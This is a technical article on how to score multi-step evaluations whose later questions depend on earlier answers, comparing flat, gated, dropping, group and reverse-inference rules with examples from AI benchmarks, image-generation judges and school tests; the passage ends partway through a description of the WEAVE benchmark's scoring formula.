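# Scoring multi-step evaluations when later questions depend on earlier answers

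## When one question depends on the answer to another

A multi-step evaluation is a test in which a mistake on one question affects others. In a physics exam, part (b) often starts from the result of part (a). Interviewers in psychiatric surveys skip blocks of questions after an early "no". Many recent tests of AI systems set a task with several stages, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. A marker can score separate questions by counting the right answers, but when questions are linked, one early mistake can ruin every answer after it, and the test's designer has to decide whether to count that as one failure or several.

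### The code-review chain

Code review gives a compact example. A reviewer, who may be a person or an AI system, receives a short program and a description of what the program should do, and then answers four questions:

1. Is there a bug?
2. On which line?
3. What causes it?
4. What is the repair?

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a real case in which a program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself on smaller and smaller pairs. In the faulty version, the pair stops shrinking. The function goes from (35, 21) to (14, 21), then keeps calling itself with (14, 21) forever. Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, rejected the program, traced the repeating calls and moved the remainder from the first position in the pair to the second. The repaired function correctly returned 7. The four answers are therefore that the program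 has a bug, that the bug is on the line where the function calls itself, that the remainder is in the wrong position, and that the fix is to move it.

These questions form a chain, which is a set of questions in which at least one depends on an earlier one. A gate is an earlier question that the test-taker must answer correctly for a later one to be relevant or answerable. A question with at least one gate is a dependent question. Here, "Is there a bug?" is the gate for "On which line?" and, indirectly, for the other two. A dependency graph has an arrow from each gate to the questions that depend on it, and no loops. The simplest graph for code review runs straight from bug to line to cause to repair.

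The last arrow in that line is disputable. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for building tests out of real bugs, points out that a programmer can stop a failure without fixing its cause, for instance by adding a check later in the code that catches the bad value. A working repair therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the bug. A designer who accepts this would draw an arrow from "Is there a bug?" directly to the repair, and the chain would branch.

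How the graph links the steps can change a model's score a good deal. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) reports scores under three graphs for engineering calculations by models that read both images and text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 when every step counted independently, 5.03 under a branching graph that followed the real dependencies, and 4.29 under a straight line in which each step depended on the one before. The straight line is too harsh because an error in an early assumption also cancels credit for later steps that don't depend on it, such as reading a dimension off a diagram.

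### Four kinds of link

An arrow shows that one question depends on another but not how, and the right way to score the later question depends largely on the kind of dependence.

"On which line is the bug?" presupposes that there is a bug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* gives the standard definition, from Belnap and Steel (1976): a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. If a meeting never happened, the only possible reply to "Was there a quorum?" is that the meeting did not take place. Philosophers call this a corrective answer, and most do not count it as a direct answer. Likewise, if a program is correct, no line number is right, and the code reviewer's best reply is that there is no bug.

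The gate can fail in two ways here. The reviewer may pass a faulty program, in which case "which line?" still has a true answer but the reviewer has no reason to offer one. Or the reviewer may flag a correct program, in which case it will usually name a line, and any line it names will be wrong. Farrag had six AI models review short Python and Java programs and corrected faulty labels in the benchmarks. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models flagged 99.2% of the faulty programs and 5.9% of the correct ones, and some of their fixes broke correct programs. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, those rates give about 9.9 justified flags and 5.3 unjustified ones, so the remaining questions have no true answer for roughly a third of flagged programs.

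Surveys skip a question when an earlier answer rules out what it presupposes. Huffman, McAlister and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of the symptom and nutrition assessment questionnaire*, studied a health questionnaire that shows its items on reflux, belching and gas only to people who have said they get indigestion. They recorded "never" for everyone else, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption, since a person can deny indigestion and still have one of the symptoms. Psychiatric interviews follow a similar rule with higher stakes. *Are there subgroup differences in the accuracy of ‘screening’ questions* explains that a respondent who does not meet the screening criteria skips the full module and receives a negative diagnosis by default.

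Recording unasked questions as negative answers can distort the associations between items. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* discusses an interview survey of 9,282 people in which interviewers asked about further symptoms of depression only if the respondent had at least one of two core symptoms, depressed mood or loss of interest. The final dataset showed unasked symptoms as absent. Anyone recorded with a further symptom but without one of the core symptoms must therefore have had the other, so the skip rule by itself pushes the two core symptoms towards a negative association among people recorded with a further symptom.

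A physics calculation works differently, because the later question uses the earlier answer as an input. Suppose a half-kilogram ball falls 20 metres, with gravity taken as 10 metres per second squared. Part (a) asks for its speed on landing (20 metres per second) and part (b) for its kinetic energy (100 joules). A student who gets 10 metres per second in part (a) and then applies the energy formula correctly will write 25 joules. Part (b) still makes sense after the mistake, and its correct answer is still 100 joules, but the mistake makes that answer much harder to reach. The question about the cause in the code-review chain is somewhat similar, because a reviewer who has settled on the wrong line will look for the cause in the wrong place.

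Sometimes a later step needs a state that an earlier step should have created. For example, an AI agent must log in before it can edit a web page. If the login fails, the agent cannot make the edit, even if it knows how. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar dependency in automatic program repair, where a pipeline first narrows a large codebase to a few candidate files, then to parts of those files, then to the places to edit. Later stages do not have access to a file that the first stage left out, so a better repair model does not help.

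The tester's pipeline design partly determines how strict such a link is. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) also used one stage to pick files and another to write the repair, but it passed the list of files on as a hint. The repairing system could look at other files, so a bad list might mislead it without making the repair impossible.

Finally, two questions may share only a text or a topic. The usual case is several comprehension questions about one passage, and *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* names the shared passage as a possible source of dependence between answers. A reader who misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of the questions, so the answers are correlated, but no answer affects another or is needed to attempt another question. *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit* (Han, 2022) takes the educational measurement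 terms for the two situations from Marais and Andrich. "Trait dependence" arises when groups of questions draw on some further ability of their own, and "response dependence" arises when the answer to one question itself changes the chance of success on the next.

Of these four links, only presupposition makes the later question irrelevant. An input link makes it harder, a missing state makes it impossible, and shared material makes the answers correlated, so treating all four alike will lead to some scoring errors. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this distinction into the grading of open-ended answers, with the grades used as a training signal for language models. A penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice, and the default setting removes the penalty entirely when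 there is no such advice. If the facts underlying an answer's use of evidence are wrong, credit for using that evidence is reduced to 60% or 20% of its value, depending on how strong the link is. The researchers chose these percentages and other values would be defensible, but the distinction between "does not apply" and "deserves less" is harder to dispute.

### What a score may estimate

A designer needs to decide what the score should estimate before choosing scoring rules, such as whether a correct answer earns credit after the system fails a question it depends on. The score could estimate at least three quantities. End-to-end success is the probability that a system completes the whole chain unaided. Skill at a step is the probability that it gets that step right when everything before it is correct. Progress is how much of the chain it completes, on average, before its first error.

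The same system can score very differently on the three measures. In this example, whose numbers are invented, an AI reviewer goes through 100 faulty programs twice. In the first run, called an own-answer run, it works from its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the second, a supplied-answer run, the tester gives it the correct earlier answers before each question. In the middle column below, a correct answer counts only if the reviewer also got everything before it right.

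| Question | Own-answer run: right so far | Supplied-answer run: right |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bug? | 50 | 50 |
| On which line? | 45 | 80 |
| What causes it? | 36 | 75 |
| What is the repair? | 27 | 70 |

End-to-end success is 27%, skill at repair is 70%, and progress, the share of all steps completed in order, is 39.5% (158 of 400). All three figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to leave the system alone with a codebase overnight needs the 27%. A team whose tests already catch and diagnose its bugs, and which only wants them fixed, would care about the 70%. Progress is most useful to a developer comparing two weak versions of a system, neither of which finishes many tasks. *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark that builds coding tasks from real sequences of software changes, adds a finer score to its pass-or-fail result because pass or fail cannot distinguish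 progress among tasks that nobody completed.

The table also shows why it is hard to judge skill at a step from an own-answer run. The reviewer found the line in 45 of the 50 programs where it noticed the bug (90%), but in only 80% of all 100 programs. The bugs it noticed were presumably the more obvious ones, which are easier to locate.

In real systems, the figures can differ widely, nearly agree, or fall anywhere in between. In Farrag's study they nearly agree. After the models had correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their repairs passed the program's tests, and other AI models judged that 99.5% of their explanations identified the defect. The models flagged 99.2% of faulty programs, so about 92 in 100 of all faulty programs ended up with a repair that passed. Because so few faulty programs were missed, it hardly matters which quantity one reports for them, at least for programs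 this short.

On larger codebases, models can fail at different stages, and the overall score alone doesn't show which. Al Awad and Ivanov gave three models the same 500 real software issues. The models resolved 44.7% of them unaided and 52.4% when told which files the reference solution had changed. Some failures therefore came from looking in the wrong files, but nearly half of the issues stayed unsolved even with the right ones, so most of the remaining failures must come from later steps.

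Some benchmarks report several scores. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a set of 102 long research tasks for AI agents, has separate scores for a correct final answer, a correct final answer with every necessary conclusion also stated correctly, the share of conclusions stated correctly, and that share adjusted for dependencies. Reporting them all takes little extra work once the individual judgments exist, and readers don't have to guess what a single number measures.

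Asking later questions can also change a model's answer to an earlier one, so a verdict inside a chain is a slightly different test from the same verdict on its own. When Farrag asked the models for a verdict alone, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs. They wrongly rejected 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The rise was larger, 5.4 percentage points, before the last round of label corrections.

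### Item response theory and local independence

Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational measurement, is the standard statistical tool for estimating ability from answers. Each test-taker has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and 0.731 when ability is one unit higher. It follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Many models add a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty and so sets how steeply the curve rises. A highly discriminating question separates test-takers of nearly equal ability. AI researchers now use IRT too. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version to 41,871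 questions from 11 benchmarks, with two further parameters for guessing and for the highest success rate that even very able models reach.

IRT estimates ability by multiplying together the probabilities of all the answers. This is valid only under local independence, the assumption that, among test-takers of equal ability, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. If a system has a 0.731 chance on each of two questions, its chance of getting both right must be 0.731 × 0.731, or about 0.534. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) explains informally that two answers should vary together only because stronger test-takers do better on both. It lists shared passages and near-duplicate questions among the common violations, and treats the assumption as an ideal that real tests meet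 to varying degrees. Ordinary benchmarks of separate questions seem to meet it fairly well. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that, after allowing for ability, the remaining correlation between pairs of questions averaged 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A gate breaks the assumption because, even among test-takers of equal ability, a wrong answer at the gate makes a right answer after it unlikely or impossible. In the strict case, *On the Modeling of Local Dependence* (Noventa, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combination "first wrong, second right" never occurs, and a model for linked questions has to allow for that.

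## How to score a question when the one it depends on was failed

A test-taker who fails one question can often still answer a later question that depends on it, and may get it right. For example, a code reviewer who names the wrong line may still propose a repair that works. The tester then has to decide how much credit to give the later answer. Testers use several rules for this, and the choice of rule can change how systems rank.

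### The rules, tried on three systems

Let r be 1 if the answer to a question is right, taken by itself, and 0 if it is wrong.

- Flat scoring counts every question on its own, whatever happened at its gates. The score is the sum of r divided by the number of questions.
- Gated scoring gives credit for a question only if it and all its gates are right. The credit c is the question's own r times the credit of every gate: c = r × c(first gate) × c(second gate), and so on. A question with no gates has c = r. The score is the sum of c divided by the number of questions.
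- Dropping takes a question out of the test when any of its gates has earned no credit. The score is the sum of c divided by the number of questions that remain.
- A group rule names some questions in a group as essential. Failing one of them reduces the score for the whole group to zero. If every question in a chain is essential, the rule becomes strict success, which gives credit for a chain only when every step is correct.
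- Reverse inference credits an earlier question because a later one that depends on it succeeded, even without a right answer to the earlier one on record.

Gated scoring and dropping have the same numerator, since a dropped question would earn no credit under gated scoring. The only difference is that gated scoring keeps that question in the denominator.

Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, each answer ten chains of four questions, and each question gates all the later ones in its chain. P gets five chains entirely right and five entirely wrong. Q gets the first two questions right and the last two wrong in every chain (1100). R does the reverse (0011).

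| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict success | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Dropping, all questions pooled | 80 | 67 | 0 |
| Dropping, averaged by chain | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Group rule, first question essential | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Group rule, last question essential | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reverse inference | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Flat scoring counts every right answer, wherever it falls in the chain, so each system scores 20 out of 40. Strict success counts only finished chains, so Q, which gets halfway through every chain, scores no better than R. Gated scoring counts right answers only up to the first mistake in each chain, so P's five finished chains are worth as much as Q's ten half-finished ones, which will seem odd to anyone who needs finished work.

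The gated rule multiplies by the gates' credit, not their raw results. If a programmer recorded only the arrow from each question to the next and multiplied by raw results, R's fourth answer would count because its third is right, and R would score 25 instead of 0.

Dropping the questions that depend on a failed one reduces the penalty for failing early. Each of P's failed chains contributes only its first question, so P has 20 right out of 25. Q fails the third question in every chain, so each chain contributes three questions and Q has 20 right out of 30. Averaging by chain gives P's failed chains the same weight as its successful ones, and Q moves ahead of P. A benchmark's "accuracy on applicable questions" is therefore incomplete without the averaging method, which can decide the ranking.

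The group rule does not account for the order of the questions. When the last question is essential, Q loses the credit for its two correct early steps, while R keeps the credit for its two late ones. Reverse inference raises R's score to full marks.

### Image scoring and the blue motorcycle

The dispute over these rules is clearest in the scoring of text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. One scoring method is to break the prompt into small questions and have a second model, the judge, answer them from the picture.

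*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used flat scoring. A language model picked out the elements of a prompt and wrote two questions about each, one yes-or-no and one multiple-choice. Another model answered the questions from the prompt alone, and the researchers discarded any question on which the two models disagreed. The score was the share of the remaining questions that the judge answered as expected. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", ten questions remained. According to the judge, the tested picture showed a dry dog that was not standing, so it scored 7 out of 10. It lost one point for the posture and two for the dryness, because two questions asked about wetness in different words.

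Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, pointed out that a judge may answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Flat scoring gives credit for the second answer. To prevent this, they built a dependency graph for each prompt. A language model lists the smallest separate facts in the prompt, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and identifies which other facts each one depends on. A yes to "Is the motorcycle blue?" then earns credit only if the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is also yes.

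The links themselves seem sound. Three experts checked every link for 30 prompts and found all of them valid. An automatic check on 160 prompts passed 99%, but this is weaker evidence because it only tested whether the thing named in the gate also appeared in the dependent question.

The case for the gates is much weaker when scores are compared with human ratings. The code released by Cho and colleagues prints the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings of 800 pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the ratings put the pictures in the same order. The code also runs the scene-graph questions without the dependency rule.

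| Judge model | TIFA | Scene graph with gates | Scene graph without gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-large | 0.352 | 0.463 | 0.464 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.436 |
| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.571 | 0.570 |

Removing the gates changes almost nothing, so where the scene graph beats TIFA, the improvement must come from the questions. Cho and colleagues had experts look for duplicates in the questions for 30 prompts. The experts found that 97.5% of the scene-graph questions were unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

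At least two things could explain why the gates matter so little here. Gating changes a score only when the judge contradicts itself, which may be rare. A picture without its main object may also rank near the bottom under either rule. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations. A correlation over 800 pictures can also hide large changes in the scores of a few of them.

Gating also increases the effect of some of the judge's mistakes on the score. If the judge overlooks a dog that is in the picture, flat scoring takes away only the points for the dog, while gated scoring also takes away the points for its wetness, posture and position. Most gates are questions about whether an object is present, which judges answer relatively well. PaLI matched human answers on 83.0% of questions about objects and 62.3% of questions about attributes such as colour or material. But a judge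 that is wrong about one object in six will still close a fair number of gates by mistake.

### Skipping a question or scoring it zero

Cho and colleagues write that dependent questions "should be skipped" after a failed gate, and in their illustration the judge never receives the question about colour. The pseudocode published with their software instead sends every question to the judge, overwrites a question's result with zero if its gate has a zero, and divides by the total number of questions. Because it overwrites results as it goes, a zero passes down a long chain of questions, provided each gate is listed before its dependents.

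"Skipped" can mean that the judge doesn't see the question, which saves computing time and is compatible with a score of zero. It can also mean that the question is left out of the average, which changes the score. In the wet dog example, suppose a picture has the beach and the ocean but no dog, and a careless judge still gives the expected answers to the five questions about the dog's posture, wetness and position. Of the other five questions, the picture fails the two about the dog itself and passes the three about the beach and ocean. Flat scoring gives 8 out of 10, scoring the five dependent questions as zero gives 3 out of 10, and dropping them gives 3 out of 5.

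Another picture does contain a dog, but the dog is dry and lying well away from the water. This picture gets the two dog questions and the three scenery questions right, so it scores 5 out of 10 under all three rules. Under dropping, the picture with no dog scores higher, 60% to 50%, so a model could raise its score by leaving out any object it was likely to draw badly. I think this rules out dropping for a score meant to describe how well a picture matches its prompt, and the published code is right to use zeros.

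Dropping the dependent question makes more sense when the score describes a single skill. A picture without a motorcycle gives no evidence about whether the model can colour a motorcycle blue, and a zero for colour would count the missing object twice. The drawback is that each model is scored on its own set of questions. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts for coloured objects, one model draws 40 of the objects and colours 36 correctly, while another draws 90 and colours 72 correctly. After dropping, the first model has the higher colour score, 90% against 80%, even though it produced half as many correct pictures and its 40 objects may have been the easy ones.

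### What came after the scene graph

A later objection was more about the questions than the scoring rule. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that splitting a prompt into questions can produce nonsense. From a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, the scene-graph method generated "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" Neither question identifies the person it is about. If later questions depend on one like these, a meaningless answer decides whether they can earn credit.

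Their alternative asks the judge one question, whether the image shows everything in the prompt, and uses the probability the judge assigns to "Yes" as the score. They compared the methods on Winoground, a set of puzzles in which two captions must be matched to two images. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge for both methods, the single question solved 29.8% of the puzzles completely, while the scene graph solved 15.5%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

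This comparison changes both the questions and the form of the answers, since the single question yields a probability and the scene graph yields yes-or-no answers. Lin and colleagues found it crucial to use probabilities. They also report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the scene-graph questions whose correct answer was "No". With a judge like that, gates rarely close and so have very little effect. The result is therefore strong evidence against this combination of questions and judge on difficult prompts, but weaker evidence against dependency graphs in general.

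Researchers still use question graphs, and they still interpret "skipped" in both ways. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes the scene-graph method as skipping the dependents of a failed question and including only valid questions in the evaluation. That description fits dropping the dependents from the score better than it fits the published code.

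*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines skipping with zeros. It works through the graph from the gates downwards and gives every dependent of a failed gate a zero without calling the judge. A question also gets a zero if the judge replies that it is irrelevant. The paper's stated reasons are that attributes of absent objects would otherwise inflate the score and that the method needs fewer calls to the judge. The number of calls matters because the score also serves as a training reward, so the judge has to run repeatedly.

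*Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026) records the judge's answer to each question and, separately, whether the question was valid given its gates. Scores for particular abilities average only the valid questions and are reported with a count of them, or as "NA" if there are none. A separate hierarchy-constrained score aggregates the questions. Keeping the two records separate seems the best of these arrangements because anyone can recompute the result under another rule.

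Some current benchmarks don't use question graphs. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) tests 18 image models on 1,000 prompts. A judge model gives each picture 56 separate scores, which are combined into scores for broader categories and an overall score. Without explicit gates, the judge still has to decide how to score the colour of a missing object, and that decision is harder for others to see.

### "Not applicable" scores

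The same choice of denominator arises wherever a benchmark allows "not applicable" as a result. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on long conversations about data that change over time, such as electricity demand or hospital measurements. It scores each task by averaging up to five components, which cover numerical accuracy, factual claims, quality of analysis, code and quality of decisions. It leaves components that do not apply out of the average instead of counting them as zeros.

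This is reasonable for the decision component. Only the most complex of the benchmark's four levels ends in a structured decision, so the component is missing for every system on the other three. Rankings within a level are safe, but comparisons between levels are slightly less so, because the top level includes a component on which GPT-5.3-Codex did unusually well. It scored 63 for decisions and 39 overall in one set of runs.

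Leaving out checks that don't apply causes problems when the system's own behaviour determines which checks apply. Kong and colleagues also score nine capabilities, each as an average over the checks that "fired". One check looks at whether a stated range of uncertainty contains the true value. If such a check fires only when the system has produced something to check, a system can score higher by stopping early. Suppose two agents each score 0.8 for reading the data and 0.8 for choosing a method. One then states a poor uncertainty range, scores 0.2 for it and averages 0.6. The other breaks down before stating a range, gets "not applicable" for that check and averages 0.8.

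Kong and colleagues gave models that answered directly, without tools, a 0 for code correctness because they produced no code to run. This prevents a model from avoiding a low score by leaving out the code, but these models had no way to run code, so the zero reflects the test conditions more than their ability. A sensible default is to choose which questions apply based on the task alone. If the choice depends on the system's answers, the tester should report the number of questions behind each average, and preferably the gated score next to it.

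### Gates in instructions and school tests

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) applies gated scoring to written instructions. Its benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no scoring questions. A question counts as a "yes" only if it and every question listed as a dependency received a "yes". The final score is the number of questions that meet this rule divided by the total number in the benchmark, so a question whose dependency failed still counts in the denominator.

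Two kinds of instruction make some questions depend on others. A conditional instruction might ask the model to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The model must choose the right branch, and every question about that branch depends on the choice. In a sequential instruction, every question about a task depends on all the questions about the previous task.

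The conditional gate makes sense, since a model that takes the wrong branch has not done what the right one required. The sequential gate is too harsh in the same way as the straight-line graph for engineering calculations. One of the benchmark's examples asks for the year the *Mona Lisa* was made, then its background, then its impact. A response that gets the year wrong gets no credit for the background or impact. Wen and colleagues say in their definition only that a later task "may" depend on the output of the one before, but the scoring treats every later task as if it did.

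Even so, the rule brought the scores somewhat closer to human preferences. With it, the scores matched people's choices on 61.4% of 500 pairs of responses, compared with 57.4% without it, a difference of 20 pairs. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of whether step-by-step reasoning harms instruction-following, also failed dependent constraints automatically, but reported the proportion of constraints satisfied for each instruction. Wen and colleagues pool the questions from all instructions, so instructions with more questions count for more.

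Some school reading tests apply the gated rule to two-part items. Part A asks what a passage implies, and Part B asks which sentence supports that reading. Each part is worth a point, but Part B counts only if Part A is right. This lowers the score a pupil can expect from guessing. With four options in each part, a pupil who guesses can expect 0.5 points out of 2 under flat scoring, but about 0.31 under the gated rule (a 1/4 chance of the first point plus a 1/16 chance of the second). If the item instead gives a single point for getting both parts right, the pupil can expect about 0.06.

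The rule also discards some information. A pupil who finds the crucial sentence but draws the wrong conclusion from it scores zero, the same as a pupil who gets both steps wrong. A teacher deciding what to explain next would do better to look at the two answers separately.

### When one failure cancels a group

Group rules suit work in which a single defect makes the whole product unusable. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) generates office-style tasks for training AI agents and keeps an attempt for training only if it passes every required criterion and meets any separate quality threshold. In one task, planning electric-vehicle charging for a campus, one attempt met 35 of 44 criteria and another met 41, and both counted as incomplete. The better plan still allocated one group of users 612 kilowatt-hours from equipment that could supply only 462.

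Hao and colleagues use a milder method for the external benchmark JobBench. A judge model passes or fails each group of criteria as a whole, and the task score is the weighted share of groups that pass. If three groups have weights of 5, 3 and 2, failing the second leaves a score of 70%, since the other two groups keep their full credit. But the formula doesn't define how serious a lapse must be to fail a group, so two judges could apply the same weights and still disagree a good deal.

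ComplexBench uses a group test for a different purpose, to catch lucky choices between branches. When annotators wrote instructions with two branches, they made the first one correct about 70% of the time, so a model could do fairly well by always taking it. To balance the positions, Wen and colleagues wrote versions of each instruction that differ only in the condition, and they gave credit for a set of versions only if the model satisfied every question in all of them. On instructions with nested conditions, GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, passed 14.9% of the sets.

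A group rule is only as reliable as the individual checks it combines. In a payroll task, the judge passed one INTERLOCK attempt on all 29 criteria, but a separate audit of the files found that the agent had withheld tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%.

### Crediting an earlier step because a later one succeeded

Apart from flat scoring, the rules so far take credit away after a failure, but *DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) can use a later success to give credit for an earlier step. It sets agents 492 financial research tasks in a collection of about two million records, and experts listed the key intermediate results, or milestones, for each task. A judge model reads the log of an agent's work and marks a milestone as reached if a value within 1% of the expected one appears in the right context. It may also infer that a milestone was reached if a later milestone that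 depends on it is correct.

One task asks for the carmaker Zeekr's 2022 asset turnover (revenue divided by assets) and the gap between that figure and the median for Chinese car manufacturers. In the reference solution, Zeekr's turnover is 1.64 and the median is 0.59, a gap of 1.05. An agent might do the whole calculation in one script and print only the gap. Gated scoring based on the log would then give it no credit, because the earlier values never appear there. Reverse inference would credit every step, which is surely more accurate, since 1.05 is hard to reach without the other two numbers.

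A correct later answer is much weaker evidence that the agent did the earlier step when the answer is easy to guess. Another type of task in the benchmark asks whether a company's revenue is higher than a certain total. Suppose 40% of agents do the preparatory step correctly and then always answer correctly, while the other 60% guess. Half the guessers get a yes-or-no question right, so only 40 of every 70 correct answers (57%) come from agents that did the step. If the answer is a number that guessers get right one time in a hundred, over 98% of correct answers come from agents that did the step.

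The same approach applies to R in the opening example. If R's two zeros mean that nobody saw the early steps, full marks may be right. If they mean that R wrote down two wrong answers, gated scoring is better, because reverse inference would overrule direct evidence of error. A tester can avoid much of this problem by recording "wrong" and "not observed" separately.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of milestones reached, but only for tasks with a wrong final answer. They acknowledge that this misses correct answers produced by accident or through flawed reasoning. Reverse inference could not easily catch those cases anyway, because it would tend to treat every step before a correct final answer as correct.

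Measuring only failures also gives each model its own set of tasks, much as dropping does. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall accuracy of 63.4% and GPT-5.4 had 23.4%, so their milestone rates of 45.1% and 18.5% come from quite different sets of failures. It isn't clear which model this favours. The stronger model's failures may be the harder tasks, which could make its rate too low, but across the eight models the average rate was higher on failed hard tasks (25.1%) than on failed easy ones (15.9%).

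## How much withholding credit changes scores and rankings

In the invented example with systems P, Q and R, switching from flat to gated scoring took R from 50 to 0. Real systems lost far less in two 2026 benchmarks that report both kinds of score. Gating lowered scores by up to 17 points and left the rankings almost unchanged. The rankings depended much more on whether a benchmark graded final answers or intermediate steps. In a third study, which used the scores to train models, a strict gate did worse than no gate.

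### Final answers, steps and gated steps

Each question in *Mr.LHDR* takes a long series of linked conclusions to answer. One shows a Penguin Books cover and asks how many years separate the completion of a library tower and a designer's graduation. The first branch leads from Penguin's founder, Allen Lane, to a publishing house named after Thomas Bodley, then to the Bodleian Library and its tower, finished around 1619. The second leads from the redesign of Penguin's logo to the firm Pentagram and its co-founder Alan Fletcher, who graduated in 1956, so the answer is 337. The 102 questions average 12.1 conclusions each, and the longest path through each question's graph of conclusions averages 10.4, so most of the graphs are close to straight chains.

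A judge model reads each response and marks the final answer and every conclusion as right or wrong. Let y be 1 if the final answer is right, and let r be 1 if the response correctly states a given conclusion. Otherwise they are 0. A question with m conclusions then gets four scores, and the benchmark averages each of them over all 102 questions:

- Final answer: y.
- Strict: y × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ.
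- Flat checklist: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m.
- Gated checklist: (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m, where c is a conclusion's credit under the gated rule.

The table gives these scores for six of the 25 systems, in per cent, with 95% intervals for the two checklist scores. The runs date from April and May 2026, and newer models have since come out, so the figures are useful for comparing scores but not for ranking today's systems.

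| System | Final answer | Strict | Flat checklist | Gated checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1 | 34.3 | 73.6 (66.8–79.7) | 70.3 (63.1–77.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 31.4 | 73.2 (66.9–79.6) | 70.1 (63.3–76.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.4 | 23.5 | 73.0 (67.4–78.4) | 69.6 (63.4–75.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4 | 24.5 | 74.4 (69.1–79.5) | 68.6 (62.4–74.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 64.5 (58.2–70.5) | 61.5 (55.0–67.8) |
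| o3 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 39.4 (31.5–47.8) | 34.1 (26.2–42.4) |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on the flat checklist and fourth on the gated one, but this difference means little. GPT-5.5's gated interval includes the scores of all three Gemini models, and the four could easily have ranked in a different order on a different set of 102 equally difficult questions. The gate also lowers most systems' scores by similar amounts. Among the 24 systems that got at least 5% of final answers right, the drop ranges from 3.0 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 8.9 (Llama 4 Maverick), and the intervals around these drops all overlap.

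The 25 systems form 300 pairs. Adding the gate to the checklist reverses the ranking in 9 of those pairs, whereas moving from final answers to the flat checklist reverses it in 59.

The most striking reversal is between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. o3 gets about twice as many final answers right, with intervals that only just touch (25.5–43.1 and 10.8–25.5), but Sonnet leads by 61.5 to 34.1 on the gated checklist, where the intervals are far apart. The gate accounts for almost none of Sonnet's lead, which is already 64.5 to 39.4 on the flat checklist, so the reversal is not evidence that the gate exposes guessing by o3.

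A more likely explanation is that o3 writes down fewer of its conclusions. The checklist covers only conclusions stated in the response, and the prompt, a question and its image, didn't ask the models to show their working. o3 got 35 final answers right but stated every conclusion in only 16 of those responses, while Sonnet did so in 16 of 18. An answer such as "337", or the full name of a Dublin swimming club, is hard to guess, so o3 had probably reached many of the conclusions it left out. The checklist reflects that o3's research is harder for a reader to check, but it is unfair to o3 as a measure of what the model worked out.

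A high checklist score does not prove that a model did any research. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no web search in these runs and still scored 70.1% with gates, presumably by recognising the image and recalling much of the rest.

### Capping credit at the weakest prerequisite

Coding tasks can be graded with tests that pass or fail, so no judge has to interpret the result. *WEAVE* has 300 tasks, each built from two to eight changes that programmers made to a real project. The agent receives the project with all of these changes removed, along with one combined description of what to add, and returns a single patch. It never sees the dependency graph, which is used only for scoring.

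Each change has its own tests. Let s be the share of them that pass. The credit for a change is the smallest of its own s and the credits of its direct prerequisites:

c = min(s, c of first prerequisite, c of second prerequisite, …)

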